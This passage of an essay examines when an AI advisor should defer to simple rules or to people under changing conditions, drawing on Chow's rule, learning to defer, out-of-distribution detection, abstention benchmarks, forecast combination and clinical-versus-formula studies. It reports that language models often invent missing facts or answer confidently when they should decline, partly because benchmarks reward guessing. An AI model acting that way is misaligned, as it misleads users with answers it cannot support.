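Scale helps most with covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes does not. Broad data are likely to include some earlier cases that resemble the new ones, as strong storms in another ocean did. The pretrained health-record models, which lost less accuracy over the years than a regression did, are probably an example. Under covariate shift, premise 3 is mostly false, and an advisor that replaced a broadly trained model with a simple rule would usually lose accuracy.

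When the relation changes, more past data can't reveal the new one, but evidence in the prompt can. An advisor that reads about a new treatment can lower its estimate of the death rate before new death counts come in, which no rule based on the latest value can do. If the only evidence is a few recent outcomes, the recency heuristic may do as well as the larger model, especially for smooth series such as exchange rates.

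There is little evidence that scale helps when nobody has considered the relevant outcome, or when people change the rules in response to events. Tests rarely include such cases because researchers need to know the possible answers to score them. Premise 3 might be true in these cases, but it has hardly more support than its opposite. For example, on March 7, 2020, a present-day model could have used the records of many epidemics to reject the straight line that Lombardy's forecasters fitted to their 15 days of data, but it could not have learned from those records that the government would quarantine the region the next day.

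## Knowing when to defer, and how

A broadly trained model may cope well with an unusual mix of patients and still miss an outcome that nobody has considered. A simple rule can help in the second situation only if the advisor recognises that situation (premise 4 of the argument for deference). Deferring to the rule must also work better than the alternatives, including combining the rule's answer with the model's (premise 5).

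### Chow's rule

In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow published what became the standard rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and deferring costs c. If the advisor's best answer is right with probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. The advisor should therefore answer only if

1 − p < c

Suppose a wrong diagnosis does €10,000 of harm and a second opinion costs €2,000, so c is 0.2. The advisor should diagnose the disease if its probability is above 80 percent, rule it out if the probability is below 20 percent, and ask for a second opinion in between. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the advisor doesn't need an exact probability outside the middle range, because it would make the same decision at 88 percent as at 96.

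Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, restate the rule for language models. If a correct answer earns one point, declining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses L points, the model should answer only if p, its probability of being correct, is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, it should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure.

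Chow's rule can fail when p, the model's reported confidence in its answer, is wrong. Suppose a wrong answer loses 1 point and a deferral loses 0.2, and take 100 cases in which the model is 90 percent sure. If it is right in 90 of them, answering them all loses 10 points, while deferring on them all would lose 20. If a new virus appears and the model is right in only 60 such cases but still reports 90 percent, answering loses 40 points, twice as much as deferring. Under Chow's rule the advisor would still answer every time, because its reported confidence hasn't changed.

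Chow assumed that the true probabilities are known. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues later showed that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) constructs an extreme case in which the test data include unfamiliar inputs and Chow's rule accepts every input that the optimal rule would reject.

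### Learning to defer

Chow's rule also puts the same price on every deferral, although some experts and some rules are better than others, and each is better at some cases than at others. In 2018, Madras and colleagues proposed training a system to take this into account, an approach called learning to defer. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, write the quantity to minimise as the average of

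(1 − r) × [model wrong] + r × [expert wrong]

Here r is 1 if the system hands over the case and 0 otherwise, and each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The best policy is to hand over a case whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right.

This can lead to the opposite decision from Chow's rule. Suppose a model is right on 85 percent of children's X-rays and 70 percent of X-rays showing metal implants, while a radiologist is right on 90 and 60 percent. The system should hand over the children's X-rays, even though the model is more confident on them, and keep the implant X-rays.

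The brackets jump between 0 and 1, so the usual training methods, which improve a model in small steps, can't minimise this quantity directly. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag avoided this problem by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. Training always rewards the system for putting probability on the true diagnosis, but rewards it for putting probability on "defer" only when the expert was right. They proved that minimising this smoother measure also minimises the original one.

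Researchers at Google and elsewhere presented CoDoC in 2023. It adds deferral to existing medical imaging models. For each past case, it needs only the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, not the scan itself. It uses these to estimate the scores at which clinicians have been more accurate than the model, and it refers new cases with those scores to a clinician. On past data from British breast screening, CoDoC would have reduced false alarms by 25 percent without missing more cancers, and would have cut clinicians' workload by about two-thirds.

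The expert in these methods could also be a simple rule, so an AI advisor could learn when to use take-the-best or the latest value. But the system needs many past cases with known outcomes. Distinguishing a model that is right 85 percent of the time from an expert who is right 90 percent of the time takes about 350 such cases if their errors are independent (two standard errors then equal the five-point gap). In the third week of a new epidemic, no such cases exist, and cases of other diseases help only if the model and the rule make errors on them similar to those they make on the new disease.

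An expert's accuracy can change too. Mou and her coauthors cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83 percent of healthy mammograms in the early morning and 72 percent in the late morning. In one of their tests, a simulated expert labelled photographs, and its accuracy fell over time as a real person's had. Ordinary learning to defer gave the right label 90.4 percent of the time, and a version that tracked the expert's changing accuracy did so 93.7 percent of the time.

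Most of that gain came from a pattern the system had learned in training. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but the system receives feedback only on the cases it hands over. If it rarely defers, it can't detect that the expert has recovered.

Mou and colleagues assume that the task stays the same. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) likewise studies a system that keeps learning while experts' strengths shift from one kind of case to another. These methods are useful when radiologists' performance changes because they are tired, but premise 4 is about a change in the disease.

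### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

An advisor with no relevant record might still detect that a case is unlike its training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. Some methods flag inputs that the model labels with low confidence, and others flag inputs whose internal representations are far from those of the training examples.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested such methods on 14 image models. They set the threshold so that each method wrongly flagged 5 percent of familiar images. On average, the methods based on uncertainty then missed over 60 percent of the unfamiliar images. In two tests with text, they missed more than 90 percent.

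This happens because a model learns only what it needs for its task. A model that has learned to tell trucks from cars may confidently label a dog as a truck because the dog has the features that distinguish trucks from cars. It may also be unsure about an ordinary photograph because the photograph shows several objects.

Li and her coauthors found problems with the common remedies as well:

- Training a model to be unsure about a collection of outliers made it better at detecting most new kinds of object, but reduced its accuracy on noisy or altered versions of familiar images by more than 10 percent.
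- Adding an "unseen" category worked only for inputs similar to the examples in it. A model that learned the category from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters and mice.
- Measuring how much the model's parameters remain in doubt became less useful as training data grew, because the model became sure of its parameters.
- Larger models improved slowly. Even with the largest one, a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images could not fully separate them.

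Detectors look better on the standard tests. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), several of them separated everyday photographs from images of butterflies and handwritten digits quite well. However, different kinds of unfamiliar image got similar scores, so the scores were a poor guide to what had changed. An advisor needs to know what changed because a routine correction is appropriate for a new scanner but not for a new disease.

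The medical results are less encouraging. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict patients' survival, using scans made with different settings. The detectors' scores often separated familiar from unfamiliar scans only weakly, and in some cases rated the familiar ones as more unusual. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten methods of predicting a model's accuracy after a shift in the data, using 1,444 trained models and 29 test sets. The methods worked for some shifts, such as artificially corrupted images, but not reliably for complex real-world changes.

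Theory offers some guarantees. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) noted that few theorists had studied shifts and declining to answer together. More recently, *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) described a method of filtering cases that rejects at most a share η of ordinary ones. On the shifted cases it lets through, the error is at most about

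(λ + error on the training data) / η

where λ is the smallest combined error that any permitted classifier could have on the old and new data. If λ and the training error are each 1 percent and η is 10 percent, the limit is 20 percent. But if the relation between symptoms and outcomes has reversed, no classifier can fit both sets of data. λ is then large, and the guarantee is empty.

The same difficulty affects every detector that uses only inputs. When news reports led healthy people to search for flu, the searches looked normal. An advisor can detect such a change only by comparing its forecasts with outcomes, which takes time. Suppose its usual error rate of 10 percent jumps to 30 percent. About three of the next ten forecasts will be wrong, but three or more errors would occur 7 percent of the time even at the old rate. After 20 forecasts, it can expect six errors, and six or more would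 occur only about 1 percent of the time at the old rate. Collecting 20 outcomes takes less than three weeks for daily forecasts but 80 years for presidential elections.

### Language models and questions they cannot answer

A language model could recognise from a question's wording that nobody can answer it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions left out a necessary fact, such as the weight of a dog that needs medicine, and others rested on a false premise or concerned events after the model's training.

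Making a model larger had almost no effect on how often it declined to answer when it should, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made these correct refusals 24 percent less frequent on average. The models often invented the missing fact, or expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to indicate this in their answers. If that is right, much of the problem is in how developers train models to respond, which should be easier to fix than an inability to recognise unanswerable questions.

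In AbstentionBench, models were good at declining to answer questions that everyone agrees have no known answer, and nearly perfect on one set of them. They were worse at recognising when their own knowledge was out of date. When the correct answer had changed since training, models that were more accurate on the other questions were worse at declining.

Kalai and colleagues blame incentives for models' tendency to guess. Most benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer, so developers who want high scores have a reason to train models that guess. The team gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and told the models how wrong answers would be scored. With a penalty of either 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

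As a simple check, the model answered each question twice and declined if the answers disagreed. With a penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to adjust how often it answers "I don't know" based on the stated reward for that answer.

Newer models are better at this, though unevenly. In November 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models gave only slightly more correct answers than incorrect ones on its difficult factual questions. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reported a best net score of 54 on a scale from −100 to 100, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy. The firm also measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.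 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 72.6 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy, up from 63.6 percent for Fable 5.

A model can get a low rate by declining too often, and one that never answered would score zero. Still, the range suggests that developers can train a model to admit ignorance if they choose to. These tests measure whether a model knows a fact that somebody else knows. But nobody can check at the time whether the past is still a guide to next month's hospital admissions, so premise 4 remains doubtful for the decisions where deference would matter most.

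### Weighting by record

An advisor can do without advance recognition by consulting the rule and the model every time and shifting weight to whichever has done better. The exponential-weights algorithm, which computer scientists developed around 1990, does this in three steps:

1. Give each of the N forecasters the same weight.
2. In each round, use the weighted average of their forecasts.
3. After the outcome, multiply each forecaster's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the loss is between 0 and 1.

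The learning rate η determines how fast the weights change. If η = 0.17 and losses total 5 for the rule and 15 for the model, the rule has about 84 percent of the weight.

The measure of success is regret, which here means the combined forecast's total loss, L, minus the total loss of the best single forecaster, L*. Its upper limit follows from the sum of the weights, W. If each weight starts at 1, W starts at N and can never fall below the best forecaster's weight, so

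ln(W/N) ≥ −ηL* − ln N

If averaging two forecasts never gives a larger loss than the average of their losses, as with squared error, one can also show that each round changes ln W by at most −η × (combined forecast's loss) + η²/8. After T rounds,

ln(W/N) ≤ −ηL + Tη²/8

Together, these give

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), and it then equals √(T ln N / 2). For two forecasters and 200 rounds, η is about 0.17 and the limit is about 8.3, or 0.04 per round.

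This result depends on no assumptions about the world and holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one an opponent has chosen to cause trouble. But it guarantees only that the combination will do nearly as well as the better forecaster, so if the rule and the model are both bad, the combination will be bad too.

The guarantee doesn't help with one-off decisions. For a single round, it limits regret to 0.59, but an even split between two forecasters already limits it to 0.5. The advisor could treat many different one-off questions as rounds, provided the same forecasters answer all of them. That would limit the average regret across the questions, but not the regret on any particular one.

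Rare disasters are another problem, because the guarantee requires losses to have a known maximum. Suppose the worst possible loss is 100 times as large as an ordinary bad one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary loss is then 0.01, and a regret of 8.3 equals about 830 ordinary losses. The guarantee is therefore worthless over 200 rounds without a disaster, since even an ordinary loss in every round would add up to only 200.

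### When the best forecaster changes

With plain exponential weights, a model's long success can delay the shift to the rule when conditions change. If the model has built up a lead of 60 over the rule, the rule has less than 0.01 percent of the weight, and it has to make up the whole 60 before the two are level.

In 1998, Herbster and Warmuth proposed a remedy called fixed share. After each round, the algorithm takes a small part of every forecaster's weight and divides the total equally among them. If it takes 2 percent from each of two forecasters, neither weight can fall below 1 percent. The rule then needs to do better by only about 28 to catch up.

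The aim is to do nearly as well as someone who knew in advance when to switch. With two forecasters and one switch in 200 rounds, there are 2 × 199 = 398 possible schedules. Applying the earlier formula as if each schedule were a forecaster limits the shortfall to √(200 × ln 398 / 2), or about 24. Fixed share achieves nearly the same result without keeping track of all the schedules. With ten switches, the limit rises to about 62, or 0.31 per round, which is very little protection. So the method can keep up with occasional changes but not constant ones.

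The philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn applied such methods to the ecological rationality school's toolbox in 2016. They call the approach meta-induction because it applies induction to the success of prediction methods instead of to events. Their preferred version weights each method by how much it has outperformed the combined forecast so far, and gives no weight to methods that haven't outperformed it. In any environment, it does at least as well in the long run as the best method available to it, and its short-run losses are provably small.

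Schurz and Thorn also point out that no way of choosing among methods is best in every environment and over every period, which they call the revenge of ecological rationality. A more specialised way of choosing can do better in environments that suit it, but only by giving up the general guarantee. Their work therefore gives the toolbox a defensible way to select methods for repeated predictions, such as the eight years of football forecasts on which they tested it, but it would have been little help to an advisor in Lombardy.

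### Switching or averaging

The simplest way to combine two answers is to average them. If two forecasts have no bias, error variances of σ₁² and σ₂², and an error correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂) / 4

If two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.44 and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the error variance of their simple average is (1 + 1.44 + 0.72)/4 = 0.79. The average is better than either forecast alone because their errors partly cancel.

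The ideal weights would be 63 and 37 percent, but they would lower the variance only to 0.76. An advisor that had to estimate them from a short record could easily lose this small gain.

In this example, averaging stops helping in any of these cases:

- The correlation rises above 0.65, because the forecasts then make too many of the same mistakes.
- The weaker forecast's variance rises above about 2.1.
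- The weaker forecast is consistently too high or too low by more than about 0.92.

Averaging forecasts can also lead to bad decisions when the forecasts describe different scenarios. If a hospital will need either no extra beds or 1,000, preparing 500 leaves it with 500 too many or 500 too few.

Switching avoids these problems if the advisor knows when to switch. Suppose a model's error variance is 1 in normal times and the rule's is always 2. In one round out of ten, conditions change and the model's error variance rises to 9, or to 100 in a more severe version. Both forecasts are unbiased, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The table includes a switch based on a detector that misses 60 percent of the changes and gives false alarms in 5 percent of normal rounds, similar to the image detectors that Li and colleagues tested.

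| Method | Average squared error, mild change | Average squared error, severe change |
|---|---|---|
| Always the model | 1.8 | 10.9 |
| Always the rule | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Plain average | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Switch with a perfect detector | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Switch with the weak detector | 1.6 | 7.0 |

When changes are mild, the plain average is almost as good as perfect switching and needs no detector, so Premise 5 is false in that case. When changes are severe, the average still contains half of the model's very large error, and an advisor without a good detector would do best to use the rule all the time. The case for outright deference is therefore strongest when the model's error could be far larger than any the rule could make. With three or more forecasts, a median offers similar protection because one extreme forecast can't move it far.

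Evidence from real forecasts mostly favours combining methods. The COVID-19 ensembles usually beat the flat baseline, mixtures generally beat 1/N, and a random forest trained to predict whether pretrained or classical methods would win did worse than always guessing the most common result. An advisor that can't tell which method will win has a good reason to combine several.

### The regress objection

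To decide between a complex model and a simple rule, an advisor has to predict which will do better. Under radical uncertainty, that prediction may be as hard as the original question. If the advisor uses a complex model to make it, the usual reasons for distrusting complex models apply again. If it uses a simple rule, somebody has to choose that rule, which raises the same problem.

Benk and Sokol illustrate the levels with a hiker at a fork in the trail. The first-order decision is which path to take, and the second-order decision is how to choose, for instance by following a rule or delegating to an AI system. They take the distinction from Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who observed in 1999 that people often make the second-order decision before the situation arises.

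A health ministry could decide in advance that, during the first 60 days of any new disease, its advisor must report the latest value and growth rate alongside its own forecast. Officials would then not have to judge the advisor during an emergency. But they would still have to choose the 60 days and the two rules without knowing what the next disease will be like, so their judgement would be no better informed than one made during the emergency.

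Members of the ecological rationality school reply that people can choose rules with other simple rules. In *Simon's scissors*, Marewski, Katsikopoulos and Guercini (2024) offer 13 "meta-heuristics" for finding new heuristics. They also require every heuristic to come with a hypothesis about the environments that suit it. People can then test their choice of rule, which is an improvement over picking one because it sounds sensible. But the toolbox objection still applies in a new environment, where nobody can test the hypothesis yet.

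Meta-induction is the strongest candidate for stopping the regress, because its guarantee holds in every environment, so the advisor doesn't need to judge which one it is in. But someone still has to choose the forecasters, the measure of loss and the learning rate, and the guarantee requires many rounds.

The objection also applies to those who would always use the complex model, since they too have chosen a method under uncertainty. It therefore does not favour the model over the rule, but it does count against the idea that simple rules let an advisor avoid difficult judgements.

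Benk and Sokol add a third level, which concerns the goals and options themselves. In their example, the AI system correctly tells the hiker that the left path is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter when a storm arrives, and slips on the wet ground. The hiker needed to know which path was safer, so a better way of choosing between two estimates of the path's length would not have helped.

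## Deferring to people, and rules that people can check

When an AI advisor's answer is uncertain, it can defer to a person instead of a simple rule. Gigerenzer recommends both, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. In the flu comparison, a one-line formula outperformed a large model, but no human forecaster took part. When psychologists have compared simple formulas with experienced people, the formulas have usually done better.

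### Clinicians against formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons, on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend or how well a student would do. In almost every case the statistical prediction was more accurate, although the clinicians had more information.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes one of the earliest formulas, a tally by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. He listed 21 facts about men seeking parole in Illinois in the 1920s, such as whether they had ever held a job, and gave each man one point for every favourable fact. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. Burgess also compared the tally with the judgments of two prison psychiatrists. The tally's predictions of success on parole were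 right 86 percent of the time, compared with 85 and 80 percent for the psychiatrists' predictions. Its predictions of failure were right 51 percent of the time, compared with 30 and 51 percent for theirs. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the tally classified everyone.

The largest review of this kind, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), covers 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas did clearly better than people in 63 of them, about equally well in 65, and worse in 8. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate.

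In Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart*, Jason Collins points out that most of the algorithms that outperformed people were simple. Many only counted the facts for and against a diagnosis, and the most complicated in Meehl's book used regression. These studies therefore support using simple rules over human judgment, but they don't show whether such rules outperform complex learned models.

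People do worse than simple rules largely because they are inconsistent. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher fitted a regression to each clinician's judgments to imitate how that clinician weighed the test results. On new patients, the regression was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, presumably because it applied the same weights every time.

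The Brier score shows what inconsistency costs. Suppose 30 percent of prisoners with a certain record reoffend. Someone who knows only the record does best by forecasting 30 percent for each of them. If the true rate is q and a forecaster's answers p vary for reasons unrelated to the outcomes, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + average of (p − q)²

Forecasting 30 percent for everyone scores 0.21. A clinician who gives half the prisoners 10 percent and the other half 50 percent on a worthless hunch scores 0.25, the same as always answering 50 percent. If the hunch is right and the two halves do reoffend at those rates, the score improves to 0.17. A clinician therefore has to know something that is not in the record to beat the formula.

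Recht argues that formulas outperform clinicians almost by definition when researchers score forecasts by their average accuracy and the future resembles the past. If outcomes no longer resemble the past at all, neither clinicians nor formulas can predict them well. Collins also leaves open whether people or formulas do better in unstable environments, because most of the comparisons took place in stable ones.

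Some laboratory evidence suggests that people do not adapt especially well to change. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) reviews a 1993 experiment in which business students forecast artificial series whose level sometimes jumped. The students were slower than exponential smoothing to detect the jumps, and they extrapolated from random noise. In a 2011 study, forecasters overreacted to recent values when the environment was stable and underreacted when it was unstable. But these forecasters saw only numbers, so they could not use the kind of background knowledge that the managers in Lombardy had.

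### Tetlock's political experts

Political experts do have background knowledge, but Philip Tetlock found no field in which they clearly beat crude extrapolation rules, such as predicting that the latest trend would continue. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts over nearly two decades. Many of the questions asked whether something, such as a country's military spending, would rise, fall or stay about the same. The experts were no better than attentive newspaper readers at long-term forecasts.

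This is good evidence against deferring to experts on long-term political questions. It does not support premise 2, because formal time-series models did better than the crude rules. It also does not apply to all human forecasting, since superforecasters do well on questions that resolve within months.

Kahneman and Klein blame the environment rather than the experts. They think large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast, and ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the embryos that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Their explanation seems right for wars and revolutions, but the success of the extrapolation rules suggests that some of Tetlock's questions involved regularities that the experts failed to use.

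### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for overriding a formula. Suppose an actuarial table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the table. No table can list every such fact, because each is rare.

Overriding the table improves predictions only if people can tell real broken legs from imaginary ones. Suppose the professor has a broken leg on two Fridays, and a clinician wrongly suspects a similar obstacle on 18 others. If the clinician predicts a Friday at home all 20 times, about four of those predictions will be right (the two real cases, plus the 10 percent of the other 18 when he stays home anyway). The table would have been right on about 16 of them. With two real broken legs, the overrides do more harm than good if the clinician makes more than two false ones.

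Meehl's answer was to keep a record of how often clinicians are right when they say a case is different. A hospital can do this for a common disease but not for a new one.

A broken leg is also not always a reason to hand over the decision. The formulas of 1954 could use only the facts on their list, but a person can tell a language model about the leg so it can revise its forecast. This works if the person knows which facts matter and mentions them. Members of the public often fail to do this when they ask about their symptoms. An advisor can reduce the problem by first asking what has changed recently.

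### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree about expert intuition but settled on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the person must have practiced enough, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Nurses who can sense an infection in a newborn before blood tests show it meet both conditions, while stock pickers do not meet the first. In either case, experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right.

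Many of the experts in Meehl's comparisons of experts with formulas had little chance to learn from their decisions. Collins notes in *Expertise* that recruiters and admissions officers seldom see how their choices turn out, and that judges get no quick feedback on parole decisions. The formulas' success is therefore weaker evidence about people whose work gives them good feedback.

The first condition, taken literally, cannot hold under radical uncertainty, because there is no stable relation between cues and outcomes to learn. But an emergency can have both regular and irregular parts. In March 2020, an intensive-care doctor in Lombardy could draw on years of experience with failing lungs, and saw within hours whether a treatment had helped. Even that experience could mislead, since some Covid-19 patients looked well despite dangerously low oxygen. The same doctor had no comparable experience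 of forecasting how many beds the region would need. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal among professionals. An advisor should therefore ask which parts of a problem a person has had the chance to learn, instead of deferring to them on all of it.

They also believe that real experts can notice when a case fits no familiar pattern. In the first diagnosis in Lombardy, for example, the anaesthetist Annalisa Malara tested a patient because his pneumonia was not responding to the usual treatment, even though official criteria did not call for a test. Premise 4 requires this kind of recognition from an advisor. But this is only one case, and nobody has counted the times when doctors suspected something new and were wrong.

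Fitted formulas need regularity too. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for using an algorithm include a body of similar cases and a low chance that changing circumstances will make the algorithm obsolete. When a whole environment becomes irregular, that irregularity is no longer a good reason to prefer either the expert or the formula.

### Theories and flying machines

People may have more to offer by forming causal theories than by recognizing patterns. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that AI systems extrapolate from past data, while people form causal theories about things that have never happened and then run experiments to bring them about. They call a belief that goes beyond the evidence a "data-belief asymmetry".

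Their example is powered flight. In 1888, the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than about 50 pounds can fly and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. The physicist Lord Kelvin also dismissed the idea, and every attempt had failed. The Wright brothers instead asked what a machine would need to fly and identified three problems: lift, propulsion and steering. They tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel and found errors in earlier figures for lift. They flew in 1903, a few weeks after the *New York Times* had estimated that success might take one to ten million years.

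A forecaster who assumed the status quo would continue would have been right about flight every year until 1903, then wrong about one of the most important inventions of the century. Simple rules and complex learned models both have this weakness. It is less clear whether this is a reason to defer to people.

Felin and Holweg concede that they picked the example of flight opportunistically, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether an unsupported belief is a delusion or ahead of its time. Otto Lilienthal also had a theory of flight, and died testing it. LeConte was reasoning about causes too when he argued that weight kept large birds on the ground. An advisor in 1900 would have had to choose among these theories, all of which came from human reasoning.

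Deciding what to try is also different from forecasting what will happen. Someone who gave the Wrights a 2 percent chance of success could still have sensibly paid for their wind tunnel, because success would have been worth far more than 50 times the cost. Their achievement is therefore compatible with careful use of probabilities, as long as the chance of success is not set at zero.

The contrast with AI has also weakened. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026) accepts that AI has significant limitations in causal reasoning but rejects a yes-or-no answer to its title question. It separates what AI can do from how much freedom organisations should give it, which also depends on whether they can verify its work. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra discovered unfamiliar rules by acting and wrote them down. This is at least a simple form of experiment, but an epidemic allows no such trials.

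### People and AI together

If people and AI know different things, a combination might do better than either. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They collected 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. From these they took 370 comparisons between the combination and whichever did better alone.

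On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone. Losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

The outcome also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. People who are good at a task seem to be better at judging when to take advice on it.

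The benchmark is demanding because an organisation facing new conditions does not know in advance whether its staff or its AI will do better. The AI systems in these experiments are also now old. But better AI could make the problem worse, since human interference could do the most harm when the AI was stronger.

People can learn to override advice well when they can see how difficult a case is. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) gave students images to classify, such as patterns of moving dots, along with advice from an algorithm that the students knew was right 70 percent of the time. Without help, students typically got about 95 percent of the easy images right and 52 percent of the hard ones. If half the images are easy, ignoring the advice gives about 74 percent correct, always following it gives 70, and following it only on hard images gives about 83.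 The students mostly adopted this last strategy, and more opportunities to learn about the algorithm made them use it and check it more.

Under radical uncertainty, a person has neither of the aids that the students had, because nobody can state the advisor's accuracy in a new situation and a hard case may look easy.

Field studies give some guidance on which overrides to accept. According to Feddersen's review, managers at a British healthcare company were good at spotting which statistical sales forecasts needed revision, and their large changes improved accuracy more often than their small ones. At a British drug company, large reductions helped, while increases, especially small ones, made forecasts worse on average. A large change probably reflects a specific fact, such as a supply shortage, while a small one is more likely to reflect a vague feeling or a wish to be seen doing something.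 An advisor could ask people to state the fact behind each override, which would also give the organisation the record that Meehl wanted.

### A bail rule that fits on a card

Even when a simple rule is no more accurate than a complex model, people may prefer it because they can check, contest and remember it. The cost in accuracy can be small. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, propose a way to build such rules, called select-regress-and-round:

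1. Select a few features by adding, one at a time, whichever most improves the fit.
2. Fit a logistic regression to those features, with a penalty on large weights.
3. Rescale the weights so that the largest is M, and round each to a whole number.

If the fitted weights are β₁ to βₖ, the final ones are

wⱼ = round(M × βⱼ / largest |β|)

With M = 3, for example, fitted weights of 1.2, 0.7 and −0.3 become 3, 2 and −1.

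Their main test was on US judges' decisions to release defendants before trial or require bail, which many defendants cannot afford. They used 165,000 cases of non-violent offences from one large city between 2010 and 2015. For this rule, they chose the two features themselves, because age and past failures to appear in court were already known to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date. With M = 10, the weights were as follows:

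| Age | Points | Past failures to appear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

Under one version of the rule, a judge releases anyone with fewer than 10.5 points. A 35-year-old who has missed court once gets 8 points and is released, while a 23-year-old with the same record gets 12 and has to post bail.

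The judges had released 69 percent of defendants without bail, and 13.3 percent of all defendants missed a court date. The rule would have released 84 percent, so half as many people would have needed bail, and an estimated 13.6 percent would have missed court. A random forest with 64 features did almost exactly as well as the two-feature rule. The judges did worse partly because they were inconsistent: some released more than 90 percent of defendants and others only half.

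These figures are partly estimates, because nobody knows whether a defendant who had to post bail would have come to court if released without it. Jung and colleagues estimated these outcomes with a statistical model. They then assumed judges had noticed an unrecorded trait that doubled a defendant's odds of release and also doubled or halved the odds of missing court. This typically changed the estimated rate of missed court dates by only half a percentage point.

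Simplicity cost more elsewhere. On 22 public data sets, rules with at most five features and weights from −3 to 3 had an average AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.92 for random forests. Jung and colleagues explain why the loss is not larger by treating simplification as noise added to a better score:

AUC of simple rule = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of full model) / √(1 + γ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and γ is the variance of the added noise divided by the variance of the full model's scores among people with the same outcome. If the full model has an AUC of 0.92, the simple rule's AUC is 0.87 when γ is 0.5 and still 0.84 when γ is 1.

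All these tests used random splits of existing data, so they measure accuracy under unchanged conditions. They show that a rule people can check can be nearly as accurate as a complex model, but not that it will stay accurate for longer.

### What checking a rule can achieve

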